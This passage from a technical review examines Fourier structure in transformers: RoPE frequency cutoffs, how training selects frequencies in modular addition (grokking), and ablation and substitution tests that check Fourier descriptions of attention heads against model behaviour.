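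Du and colleagues also varied the cutoff in Qwen3-8B, with texts of about 32,000 tokens. The score was highest when the cutoff was slightly below one full period. A longer cutoff lowered it somewhat, and a much shorter one lowered it a lot. The best cutoff was therefore nearly twice the half-cycle that Wu and colleagues allow. This suggests that a trained model can also use the second half of the cycle, though it doesn't refute their theorem, which is about choosing a frequency for one wave.

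A previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B shows one reason the repetitions might do harm. The head uses only 7 of its 64 pairs strongly. Besides the main line at offset 1, its attention matrix has many fainter diagonals at larger offsets, where the fast waves nearly realign. The cutoff removes these fainter diagonals. Du and colleagues prove that the logits must nearly repeat within a certain distance, which is generally shorter when fewer pairs matter. Unwanted peaks may therefore be a bigger problem for a Fourier-sparse head.

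The cutoff removes the repetition, but it also removes each pair's comparison of content for distant tokens, so the improvement in Qwen3-8B could come from less noise in the content part. An experiment that held each pair's rotation fixed beyond one period, instead of deleting its contribution, would separate the two explanations.

Training with the cutoff from the start is a cleaner test of whether models need the repetitions. Du and colleagues did this with GPT-2 models of three sizes, using RoPE and texts of 2,048 tokens. If the heads have GPT-2's usual 64 coordinates, 21 of the 32 pairs complete at least one cycle within that length, so the cutoff affects most pairs. The models had about the same loss as standard ones at 2,048 tokens and substantially lower loss at 4,096. At the longer length, the medium-sized model reached 3.10, compared with 3.33 for a model that had the cutoff only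 at test time.

They also trained the smallest model on number sequences in which each term is the sum of the previous four, modulo 1,000, so the dependency width is exactly 4. When the sequences doubled in length, the model with the cutoff kept 82.8% of its attention on nearby tokens, compared with 76.7% for the standard model. The standard model's loss also rose more, even though the relevant tokens were just as close as before. One could use this task to test the span hypothesis directly by changing the number of terms in the sum and measuring how the spectrum of a fully trained head responds.

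## How does training select frequencies in modular addition?

The waves discussed so far run over token positions, but those in the best-known Fourier analysis of a small transformer, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), run over the values of numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum is 113 or more. A wave of frequency 14 completes 14 cycles as an input number goes from 0 to 112. Its value for 50 is the same wherever 50 appears, so the wave is unrelated to how far back a head attends.

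The two cases are easy to confuse because both involve attention heads, a Fourier transform and a few strong frequencies. Modular addition is still worth examining closely because it has the most detailed theory of how training selects particular frequencies, and parts of that theory may also apply to positions.

### The task and the algorithm

Each input is a number $a$, a number $b$ and an equals sign, and the model gives its answer at the equals sign. The transformer has one layer with four heads, learned position vectors, and a feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorized these pairs and generalized to the others only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

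The trained model uses waves with frequencies $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos\omega_k a$ and $\sin\omega_k a$ for a few values of $k$, and the embedding of $b$ has the same form. The attention and feed-forward layers multiply these to get the cosine and sine of $\omega_k(a+b)$. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(\omega_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

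All the waves peak together at the correct answer. Subtracting 113 requires no separate step, because every wave completes a whole number of cycles over 113 numbers.

The model relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not clearly separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five waves have equal amplitude, the correct answer's total score is 5 and the wrong answer's is about 1.4. Adding the waves reduces the false peaks of each one, much like adding the waves of periods 4, 16 and 64 in the earlier example of a sharply focused head.

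### Attention from the equals sign

Only the attention from the equals sign affects the answer. Its token and position never change, so each head has the same query for every input. The equals sign gives itself just 0.1–0.4% of the attention, which leaves two keys to consider. Write the logit for $a$ as $T[a] + D_0$ and the logit for $b$ as $T[b] + D_1$. Here $T$ is a lookup table with one entry for each of the 113 numbers, and $D_0$ and $D_1$ come from the position vectors. With two keys, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, and the attention weight on $a$ is

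$$\alpha = \sigma\big(T[a] - T[b] + D_0 - D_1\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Both input numbers use the same table because the head applies the same key matrix at both positions. The head's whole positional kernel is the single value $D_0 - D_1$, which must be close to zero because the measured weights are symmetric around 1/2. Position therefore has almost no effect on how these heads divide attention between the two inputs, and their periodic attention comes entirely from the input numbers.

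In each head, one frequency accounts for nearly all of the table:

| Head | Frequency | Share of the table's variance | Size of the wave in the attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 99.0% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 42 | 95.2% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 52 | 99.1% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 42 | 92.4% | 0.26 |

The last column is the size $\gamma$ in the approximation

$$\alpha \approx \tfrac12 + \gamma\big[\cos(\omega a + \theta) - \cos(\omega b + \theta)\big]$$

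which explains 98–99% of the variance in the attention weights. It works because the sigmoid is close to a straight line over the range the heads use. Nanda and colleagues give that range as roughly −5 to 5, but the measured waves fit a narrower one. If the table is a wave of amplitude 1.75, the difference between two entries runs from −3.5 to 3.5 and the attention weight from 0.03 to 0.97. The best straight line then has $\gamma \approx 0.30$ and explains 97% of the variance, close to the 97.5% that Nanda and colleagues report. A range of −5 to 5 would give 94%.

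### What the heads pass on

A head's output is $\alpha\, v(a) + (1-\alpha)\, v(b)$, where $v$ is the value vector of each number after the head's output matrix. Substituting the approximation, and measuring phases so that $\theta = 0$, gives

$$\tfrac12\big(v(a)+v(b)\big) + \gamma\,(\cos\omega a - \cos\omega b)\,\big(v(a)-v(b)\big)$$

The second term multiplies a wave from the attention weights by a wave from the values, which is what the addition formulas require. In heads 0 and 2, the values carry almost nothing but the head's own frequency. For a part of $v$ that varies as $\sin\omega a$, the product is

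$$(\cos\omega a - \cos\omega b)(\sin\omega a - \sin\omega b) = -\big[1-\cos\omega(a-b)\big]\sin\omega(a+b)$$

So the sine of the sum already appears in the attention layer, multiplied by an unwanted factor that depends on $a-b$. This factor is zero when $a=b$, because both keys then have the same value vector and the attention weights make no difference.

Heads 1 and 3 work differently. Their tables are almost exact opposites, so their attention weights on $a$ add up to about 1. Their value paths are nearly identical and carry all five frequencies. Adding the two outputs gives

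$$\alpha v(a) + (1-\alpha)v(b) + (1-\alpha)v(a) + \alpha v(b) = v(a) + v(b)$$

and the waves in the attention weights cancel. Nanda and colleagues conclude that these heads amplify the embeddings. They speculate that weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, keeps the embeddings small and leaves the heads to make up the difference.

However, two heads with flat attention would produce the same total, so the explanation accounts for the values these heads carry but not for their periodic attention. Both heads would look strongly periodic on an attention map, even though their periodicity has almost no effect on the output.

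Attention also does only part of the multiplication. Heads 0 and 2 form products at frequencies 35 and 52, so the feed-forward layer must form the products at 14, 41 and 42. Most of its neurons specialize as the heads do, with a single frequency explaining over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512. Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained similar one-layer transformers in *Sparsity Moves Computation*. Without the feed-forward layer, these models were right only 1.3% of the time, barely above chance.

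### How the data lead to waves

None of this explains why training finds waves. Most of the theory on this question covers a simpler network with no attention. Each of its neurons has a weight $u_a$ for every value $a$ of the first number, $v_b$ for every value $b$ of the second, and $w_c$ for every possible answer $c$. The neuron adds $w_c\, g(u_a + v_b)$ to the score of answer $c$, where $g$ is a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU.

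Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the start of training from the statistics of the data. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer about the same probability. Suppose it trains on all pairs of numbers modulo a prime $P$. The main part of the change in $u_a$ is then

$$\frac{du_a}{dt} = c\Big[\frac1P\sum_b v_b\, w_{a+b} - \bar v\,\bar w\Big] - \lambda u_a$$

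where $c$ is a constant, bars denote averages, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The subscript $a+b$ appears because $a+b$ is the correct answer, with the sum taken modulo $P$.

The sum over $b$ compares the list $v$ with the list $w$ shifted by $a$ places. Waves are eigenvectors of every such shift, for the same reason that they are eigenvectors of a circulant matrix. After a Fourier transform, each nonzero frequency $k$ therefore has its own equations:

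$$\frac{d\hat u_k}{dt} = C\,\hat w_k\,\hat v_k^{*} - \lambda\hat u_k, \qquad \frac{d\hat v_k}{dt} = C\,\hat w_k\,\hat u_k^{*} - \lambda\hat v_k, \qquad \frac{d\hat w_k}{dt} = C\,\hat u_k\,\hat v_k - \lambda\hat w_k$$

The hats mark complex Fourier coefficients, and the star reverses the sign of a coefficient's phase. Each equation contains coefficients from only one frequency, so the frequencies evolve almost separately while the weights stay small. Wang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of around 0.9 between the approximate gradient and the real one.

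The equations contain only products of weights because one number alone gives no information about the answer. If $a$ is 50 and $b$ is unknown, all answers are equally likely. A linear activation has no term that combines the two numbers. Wang and colleagues found that networks with linear or tanh activations generalized poorly, while those with ReLU or $x^2$ generalized well.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the activation function after training. A ReLU network trained on addition modulo 23 kept its perfect accuracy when they replaced ReLU with $|x|$, $x^2$ or $x^4$, but its accuracy fell to chance, about 4%, when they used $x$ or $x^3$.

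Changing the operation tests whether the waves come from the data. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, with 64 possible inputs. For XOR, the same derivation predicts patterns of +1 and −1 known as the Hadamard basis, and the neurons that grew developed those patterns. A general tendency of neural networks to learn sinusoids would not explain this result.

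### How one frequency takes over a neuron

At random initialization, every neuron contains a mixture of all frequencies. To see why one usually takes over, suppose that the three coefficients at some frequency start with the same amplitude $A$. Let $\delta$ be the phase of $u$ plus the phase of $v$ minus the phase of $w$. It is zero when the output wave peaks at the sum of the numbers where the two input waves peak. The three equations then reduce to two:

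$$\frac{dA}{dt} = C A^2\cos\delta - \lambda A, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} = -3CA\sin\delta$$

The factor $A^2$ means that a frequency with twice the amplitude grows four times as fast. The cosine makes growth fastest when the phases agree, and the second equation gradually brings them into agreement. He and colleagues analyse a network that uses the same weights for both inputs. Without weight decay, their system reduces to the same pair of equations if the input amplitude is $\sqrt2$ times the output amplitude. (Their printed equation for the phases has one sign wrong, as their own conservation law shows.)

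For a numerical example, set $C = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$ and follow four frequencies in one neuron:

| Starting amplitude | Starting misalignment $\delta$ | Amplitude at time 99 | Time when the solution diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0° | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.012 | 90° | 0.46 | 101 |
| 0.009 | 0° | 0.08 | 111 |
| 0.012 | 150° | 0.014 | 170 |

An 11% starting advantage, 0.010 against 0.009, grows into a twelvefold lead. Misalignment can cancel an advantage in size. A misalignment of 90° lengthens the time to divergence by 21%, so the frequency in the second row narrowly loses even though it starts 20% larger. At 150°, the amplitude shrinks at first and the time to divergence doubles.

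The approximation holds only while the weights are small, so real weights don't diverge as it predicts. By the time it fails, the weights for one frequency are usually much larger than those for the others.

He and colleagues call this a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the frequencies' starting values determine which one dominates a neuron. They prove that the frequency with the smallest misalignment dominates, assuming that all frequencies in the neuron start with the same amplitude. Their evidence that starting amplitude also matters comes from simulations.

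Wang and colleagues tested the predictions neuron by neuron, using addition modulo 7 and a network of 50 neurons. They started the real network and the simplified equations from identical weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the prediction was correct for 93% of those. There are only three frequencies modulo 7, so guessing would be right a third of the time. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from about 25 neurons in a very small problem.

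### What weight decay does

Weight decay adds a threshold to this competition. In the simplified equations with $C = 1$, a frequency keeps growing only if it would diverge before time $1/\lambda$ without decay. With $\lambda = 0.0095$, this limit is about 105. The first two frequencies in the table would diverge before then, so they keep growing, while the other two shrink to zero. If no frequency in a neuron meets this condition, the whole neuron shrinks to zero.

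Larger networks behave in much the same way. Wang and colleagues trained 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113, with random labels on 10% of the training examples. Most neurons shrank towards zero, while the few that grew had strongly concentrated spectra. The strength of weight decay determined what the network learned:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Memorizes all training labels, gets new pairs wrong |
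| 0.0001 | Learns addition and also memorizes the random labels |
| 0.0005 | Learns addition and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Fails to learn |

In the equations, one frequency outgrows the others even without weight decay ($\lambda = 0$). Weight decay matters more when the network trains on only some of the pairs and can memorize them. He et al. trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 and found that all frequencies in a neuron grew during memorization, at different rates. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the strongest kept growing, and the test loss fell sharply.

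The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained never learned the general solution without regularization. Dropout worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Nanda and colleagues write, in both the text and a figure caption, that stronger weight decay brings generalization sooner, but the epoch counts in the text show the opposite, probably because two of them are swapped.

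### Sparse neurons in a network that uses every frequency

Competition within neurons doesn't make the whole network Fourier-sparse. In the network that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23, each of the 512 neurons kept only one frequency, but together they covered all 11 frequencies. The neurons at each frequency had evenly spread phases and similar amplitudes.

Random starting weights are enough to explain this coverage. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that a neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the nonconstant frequencies, if the network has a quadratic activation and trains on the complete addition table. If 512 neurons each take one of 11 frequencies at random, the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible. The theorem also covers other operations in which the order of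 the inputs doesn't matter.

Full coverage also improves the answer. The sum of all 11 waves is 11 at the correct answer and −1/2 everywhere else, which is the sharpest peak possible. The real network does slightly worse because each neuron's contribution also depends on $a-b$, as the attention products did. He and colleagues calculate that a fully covered network with a quadratic activation gives scores proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer, 4.75 for the wrong answers $2a$ and $2b$, and −1 for all others. In their experiments with a fixed number of neurons, using fewer frequencies reduced the gap between the correct answer and the rest.

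A wide network reliably covers every frequency and spreads the phases evenly, though a narrower one can also solve the task. With only 50 neurons, each assigned one of 11 frequencies at random, the chance of missing at least one frequency would be about 9%.

The transformer, by contrast, uses only five of its 56 available frequencies. If each of its 512 neurons settled on a frequency independently, the chance that at least one frequency would go unused would be about 0.6%. Something must therefore link the neurons, and competition within individual neurons can't explain why the network as a whole uses so few frequencies.

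The shared embedding likely helps explain why the transformer uses only a few frequencies. In the two-layer network, every neuron has its own weight for each number, whereas all heads and neurons in the transformer read the same 128-dimensional embeddings. All 56 frequencies would fit in 112 dimensions, so capacity alone doesn't force the model to use only a few. But every neuron can use a frequency that is already in the embedding, while adding a new one requires extra embedding weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training may therefore favour adding neurons to the existing frequencies.

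The explanation is an inference, since the theorems about competing frequencies assume that each neuron has its own input weights. Some of the transformer results fit it. The embedding becomes sparse most quickly late in training, when weight decay removes the memorized solution. Models trained with dropout instead of weight decay had five to nine key frequencies, and their embeddings were not Fourier-sparse. However, Nanda and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the dropout results: the models had not trained long enough, and dropout requires redundancy.

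The number of frequencies a trained network uses depends little on how many are available. One-layer transformers used three or four for addition modulo 53 and four or five modulo 109. We can't tell from these runs whether the number would grow with more neurons, because the runs also differ in other ways, such as the modulus and the amount of data.

Sparsity in individual neurons also depends on the design of the feed-forward layer. Smithline and Mascioli measured the share of each neuron's power at its strongest frequency, with the activation treated as a function of $a+b$ modulo 113:

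| Feed-forward layer | Average share at the strongest frequency |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.48 |
| Gated | 0.17 |
| Gated mixture of experts | 0.16 |

A mixture of experts sends each token through one of several smaller layers, and a gated layer multiplies two sets of activations. All four designs reached about 100% accuracy. In the gated models, Fourier structure still appeared in a few principal components, although single neurons mixed the frequencies. So a network can compute with waves even when its neurons are not sparse. Sparse neurons also don't imply that the network uses only a few frequencies, since together they can cover all of them.

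### Why the winners are random here but may not be over positions

Five transformers that differed only in their random seed ended up with different frequencies:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main model | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The 20 entries include 17 different frequencies. Drawing sets of these sizes at random from 1 to 56 would give about 17 different ones on average, so there is no sign that training favours particular frequencies.

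Training is equally likely to select any nonzero frequency, because multiplying all the numbers by a nonzero constant changes neither the task nor the distribution of the random starting weights. For example, if every number is multiplied by 3 modulo 113, the addition table is still correct, since $3a + 3b = 3(a+b)$, but a wave of frequency 14 in the new labels has frequency 42 in the old ones. Because 113 is prime, for any two nonzero frequencies, some multiplier turns one into the other.

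This argument fails for token positions, although that conclusion comes from reasoning about symmetry and none of these studies tests it. Multiplying every position by 3 would move neighbouring tokens three places apart. In most text, a token is related more closely to its neighbour than to the token three places back, so the relabelled data would have different statistics. Frequencies over positions are therefore not interchangeable, and the data can favour some of them. For example, it can favour slow waves when the relation between tokens weakens gradually with distance.

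Language modeling and modular addition share the shift symmetry that produces waves, but only modular addition also allows rescaling. If this reasoning is right, language models trained on the same text with different seeds should develop position vectors with similar wavelengths, while models trained on modular addition should continue to learn different frequencies.

The phases should also differ between modular addition and positional heads. In modular addition, each neuron's input phases can take any value as long as its output phase matches, and He and colleagues found them spread evenly around the circle. In a positional head, the phases set the preferred offset, so the task constrains them regardless of the random seed.

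## How is a Fourier description of a head tested against the model's behaviour?

The Fourier spectrum of a model's vectors can stay almost the same while the model's accuracy collapses. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. In one run, accuracy fell from 100% to 19% within ten training steps. The five strongest frequencies in the model's final vectors were the same before and after the fall, and the two power spectra, across all 56 frequencies, had a cosine similarity of 0.99. In five similar collapses, restoring the output layer from one step earlier raised accuracy from 1–66% to 91–100%, which shows that the damage was in the output layer, a part of the model that a spectrum of the vectors doesn't cover.

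So a Fourier description needs tests against what the model does. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Test | Measurement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the logits and weights from a few waves | Share of attention on the wrong keys | Equal-rank approximation in another basis |
| Put the few-wave kernel into the running model | Change in loss | The same, plus a constant kernel |
| Remove the named frequencies | Rise in loss on a task that uses the head | Random frequencies of equal power |
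| Keep only the named frequencies | Loss that remains | Random frequencies of equal power |
| Predict behaviour at new lengths or offsets | Error of the prediction | A description without waves |

All five tests need networks trained from several seeds. In modular addition, networks with different seeds use different frequencies, so each network needs its own list of frequencies. A list from another seed also makes a good control. For example, removing frequency 14 should harm only the networks that use it.

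### Rebuilding the attention weights

The softmax exponentiates the logits, so overestimating one key's logit by 1 multiplies that key's weight relative to the others by $e \approx 2.7$. A key with a true weight of 0.5 would get 0.73.

A high share of explained variance doesn't rule out such errors. Suppose a head's logits fall by 0.1 per offset over 64 offsets, from 0 to −6.3. A fit that explains 99% of their variance can still miss one logit by almost 1.5, if all the error is at that offset. If the fit is too high by that much at offset 0, it predicts an attention weight of 0.32 there instead of 0.095.

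A limit on the largest error is more useful. If no logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$, no weight is off by more than a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$, which is 1.22 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Any error shared by a whole row should be subtracted before measuring $\varepsilon$. The simplest method is to compare the weights directly, by halving the sum of the absolute differences in each row. This gives the share of attention that the approximation moves to the wrong keys.

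### Substituting the kernel into the running model

Even an exact match of the weights leaves open whether the rest of the model uses them. A substitution test measures this:

1. Split the head's logits into the positional kernel and the terms that involve content.
2. Replace the kernel with a sum of $K$ waves, and leave the content terms alone.
3. Run the model on new texts and record the loss $L_K$.
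4. Repeat with a constant kernel, which has no preference among offsets, and record $L_0$.

With $L$ for the loss of the original model, the share of the kernel's effect that the waves recover is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_K}{L_0 - L}$$

If the original loss $L$ is 3.20, and the loss is 3.50 with a constant kernel ($L_0$) and 3.23 with three waves, then the waves recover 90% of the loss difference between the constant and original kernels. When $L_0$ is almost equal to $L$, this share is uninformative because the model's loss hardly depends on the kernel.

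Comparing the waves with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the same rank tests whether they are a good basis. A kernel with $K$ frequencies has rank $2K$. The SVD gives the best least-squares approximation at any given rank, so the waves can match its error on the logits but cannot improve on it. However, the SVD has far more freedom to fit the kernel. On 128 positions, a rank-6 approximation has 1,500 adjustable numbers, while three waves have nine (a frequency, an amplitude and a phase each). If the waves recover nearly as much of the loss as the SVD, they compress the kernel well. Six random dimensions provide a baseline for how much an arbitrary subspace of that size would recover.

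Nanda and colleagues made a similar substitution in their modular-addition transformer, but for neurons instead of attention kernels. They replaced the activations of the 433 neurons that a single frequency describes well with the fitted functions and left the other 79 unchanged. The loss on new pairs rose by 3%, from $2.41 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$, and accuracy didn't change.

### Removing the named frequencies

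A substitution can succeed even if some of the waves are unnecessary, so frequency ablation removes particular waves to test whether the model depends on them. Two experiments described earlier did this. Leaving fast RoPE pairs unrotated weakened slash heads, while averaging GPT-2's position vectors over ten neighbours erased fast waves with little effect on the output.

In the modular-addition transformer, Nanda and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the scores of the possible answers. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. The map from the neurons to the answers uses almost only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When they removed these from the 512-dimensional neuron activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers (4.73).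 Removing ten random directions would be the matching control.

The same task has a different-looking result in a recurrent network, which has no attention and reads the tokens one at a time while updating a hidden state. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found six key frequencies in such a network and removed them from its output layer, first one at a time and then cumulatively:

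| Frequency | Accuracy without it | Accuracy without it and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% (chance) |

Removing any one frequency has little effect here, but removing all six makes the network fail. Removing them only one at a time would not have revealed this redundancy. The cumulative results probably depend on the order of removal, so they are worth repeating with several random orders. Networks from other training runs had six to eight key frequencies.

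The two networks may be more alike than they seem, because Nanda and colleagues report loss and Rangamani reports accuracy. If the loss starts at $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ and rises ten-thousandfold, the model still gives the correct answer a probability of 99.8%.

The fifth row, where one frequency remains, fits the earlier point that a single wave barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. Small errors elsewhere in the network are then enough to rank a wrong answer above the correct one.

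### What counts as a fair random removal

Removing random frequencies shows how much any removal harms the model's performance, but the random set should have the same total power as the frequencies named in the description. Otherwise, the named frequencies may seem special only because they have more power. If they hold most of the power, no other set can match it, but one can instead move their waves to other frequencies while keeping the amplitudes the same.

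For a positional head, the phases matter too. If you change the frequencies of the waves in a previous-token head without adjusting their phases, the waves no longer peak together at offset 1, and the head fails for that reason alone. A more informative control changes the frequencies but keeps every peak at offset 1. If the head still works, it needs waves that peak there but not those particular frequencies.

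### Removing the direction-sensitive part of RoPE

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* removes half of each wave instead of whole frequencies. As shown earlier, each frequency pair adds $a_f\cos(\omega_f r) + b_f\sin(\omega_f r)$ to a RoPE head's logit $s(r)$. A cosine has the same value at $r$ and $-r$, while a sine changes sign. The difference between looking back $r$ tokens and looking ahead $r$ tokens is therefore

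$$s(r) - s(-r) = 2\sum_f b_f \sin(\omega_f r)$$

Without the sines, the kernel is symmetric. The sines matter even in a causal model, where the mask hides every later token, because they also set the phase. Without its sine part, a wave $A\cos(\omega r + \varphi)$ becomes $A\cos\varphi\cos\omega r$, which peaks at offset 0 or half a cycle away, but never in between.

In the previous-token head that Wendler built by hand, with 64 coordinates and his factor of 100, the logit at offset 1 is 13.5 higher than at offset 0. Without the sines, it is 9.6 lower than at offset 0, so the head attends to the current token instead of the previous one.

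*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* tested this in three language models, removing the sines from one head at a time. It measured the loss on induction with repeated random sequences. Induction heads usually depend on an earlier previous-token head, which gives each token information about its predecessor. In each model, one head stood out:

| Model | Head | Induction loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
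| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In a head's label, the number before the point is the layer and the number after it is the head. In Pythia-410m, the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 0.59 to 0.11.

Each of the three heads ranks first or second in its model by how strongly it attends to the previous token. If the largest effect fell on a random head, that head would be in the top two less than 1% of the time in each model. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* had predicted this kind of head in advance, which makes the result stronger than if the explanation had come after a search for damage.

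Removing the sines from one head changed the induction loss by less than 0.01 for 92–99% of heads. These include other heads that give the previous token more than half their attention. Those heads may be redundant, as the frequencies in the recurrent network were, and removing the sines from several of them at once would test that. In Llama, the strongest previous-token head, which is in the first layer, was also not the critical one. The paper attributes this to the layer being too early to feed induction, though later heads could in principle read its output.

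The choice of behaviour to measure matters as much as the choice of frequencies. GPT-2 has no RoPE, so *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* removed the antisymmetric part of a head's query-key matrix, the part whose contribution changes sign when query and key swap places. Removing it from any one head raised the loss on ordinary text by at most 0.02, but removing it from one induction head raised the loss on the induction task from 0.21 to 1.77. No summary of the heads' spectra predicted which heads would need the antisymmetric part.

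Models can learn induction without sines, so the damage also doesn't show that a model has to use them. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* trained two-layer transformers with RoPE from scratch on a task that requires induction, with a penalty that drove the sine part to zero. With five seeds per condition, these models took about 1.4 times as long to develop induction as models trained without the penalty, but reached the same final level. Their previous-token heads still peaked at offset 1, using cosines alone.

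Two cosines with coefficients of opposite sign can add up to a peak at offset 1 without any sines. For example, $10\cos(0.5\,r) - 3\cos r$ is 7.00 at offset 0, 7.16 at offsets 1 and −1, and 6.65 at offset 2, and the causal mask removes the matching peak at offset −1. The trained language models therefore depend on their sines because of the solution they found, though other solutions exist.

### Keeping only the named frequencies

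If the waves in the Fourier description are the whole mechanism, the model should still work when everything else is removed. This is a stricter test than removing the waves, because the model loses anything the description leaves out.

The modular-addition transformer passes this test easily. Its original loss was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. The loss fell by 70%, to $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$, when Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the answer scores, and by 50%, to $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, when they kept only the ten directions in the neurons. But all three losses correspond to a probability near 1 for the correct answer, so the safe conclusion is that the rest of the computation isn't needed.

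Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, ran the test with a random control, in networks without attention that add modulo 31. They ranked the 15 available frequencies by their power in the first layer's weights, then kept or removed the strongest ones. For comparison, they did the same with frequencies drawn at random, 20 times per network. Averaged over five seeds, the accuracy on new pairs was:

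| Number of frequencies | Keep strongest | Keep random | Remove strongest | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

In every seed, removing the strongest frequencies reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones, for sets of 2 to 14 frequencies. Removing six random frequencies still reduced accuracy by over a third, so a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence. Because the random sets had less power than the strongest sets, the table shows that large waves matter more than small ones, but it doesn't show that their particular frequencies matter.

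The number of frequencies a network needs depends on how it was trained. Networks trained by standard backpropagation needed an average of 6.7 frequencies, taken in order of strength, to reach 95% of their full accuracy. Networks trained by deep feedback control, where a controller's correction signal replaces the usual gradient, needed 9.3. Both counts are a large share of the 15 available frequencies, so these networks are much less sparse than the transformer with 5 frequencies out of 56.

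### Following the waves through training

Nanda and colleagues also turned removal and retention into two measures that they could follow during training:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the constant and the terms for waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies.
- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and uses only the training pairs.

A memorized answer should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five of them should barely affect it. The same removal should destroy an answer computed with the waves.

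For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as expected if the model was memorizing. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses stayed flat. The loss on new pairs dropped suddenly only after that. The model had therefore begun to rely on the waves thousands of passes before its answers to new pairs improved. Both measures can be computed only after training, because the key frequencies are identified from the finished model.

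### When the filter supplies the answer

Keeping waves in $a+b$ has a weakness that Janati and colleagues made precise. Take a term whose frequency is $k$ in $a$ and $l$ in $b$. If you raise $a$ by $t$ and lower $b$ by $t$, the sum stays the same and the term is multiplied by

$$e^{2\pi\sqrt{-1}\,(k-l)t/p}$$

with $p = 113$. Averaged over all $t$, this factor is 1 if $k = l$ and 0 otherwise. Keeping all the terms with $k=l$ is therefore exactly the same as averaging the model's output over the 113 pairs with the same sum:

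$$h_{\text{filtered}}(a,b) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{t=0}^{p-1} h(a+t,\ b-t)$$

The filter groups the inputs by their correct answer, so it can turn a model that can't add into one that can. Janati and colleagues showed this with a lookup table that stores the answers to 3,830 training pairs and outputs zero for every other pair. It is right on about 0.9% of new pairs, which is chance. After filtering, it is right on 100% of them, because each sum has about 34 stored pairs on average and they all contribute the correct answer.

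In the trained transformers, the same filter gave exactly 100% accuracy at all 43 solved checkpoints tested. Given the lookup table's score, this is little evidence that the transformers compute with waves. In another run, the filtered accuracy was already 95% when the unfiltered model got only 0.3% of new pairs right.

Using only a few frequencies still doesn't distinguish a trained transformer from a lookup table. If the lookup table weights each stored answer by how rare it is in the training set, it reaches 100% accuracy with just the constant and any one of the 56 frequencies. Moving power to other frequencies doesn't distinguish them either, since it reduced the filtered accuracy to 2.6% in a trained transformer and to about 3% in the lookup tables.

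A fitted formula can also give correct answers without describing the network well. Sager and colleagues fitted waves in $a+b-c$ to the score of each candidate answer $c$. The fit explained only 57% of the variance for the standard networks, yet the formula alone classified every new pair correctly. This accuracy is weak support for the waves, because a sum of such waves peaks at the correct answer whenever its coefficients are positive. A fit to a lookup table's stored answers would also get every new pair right. The 57% is better evidence about these networks, and the fit leaves much of their output unexplained.

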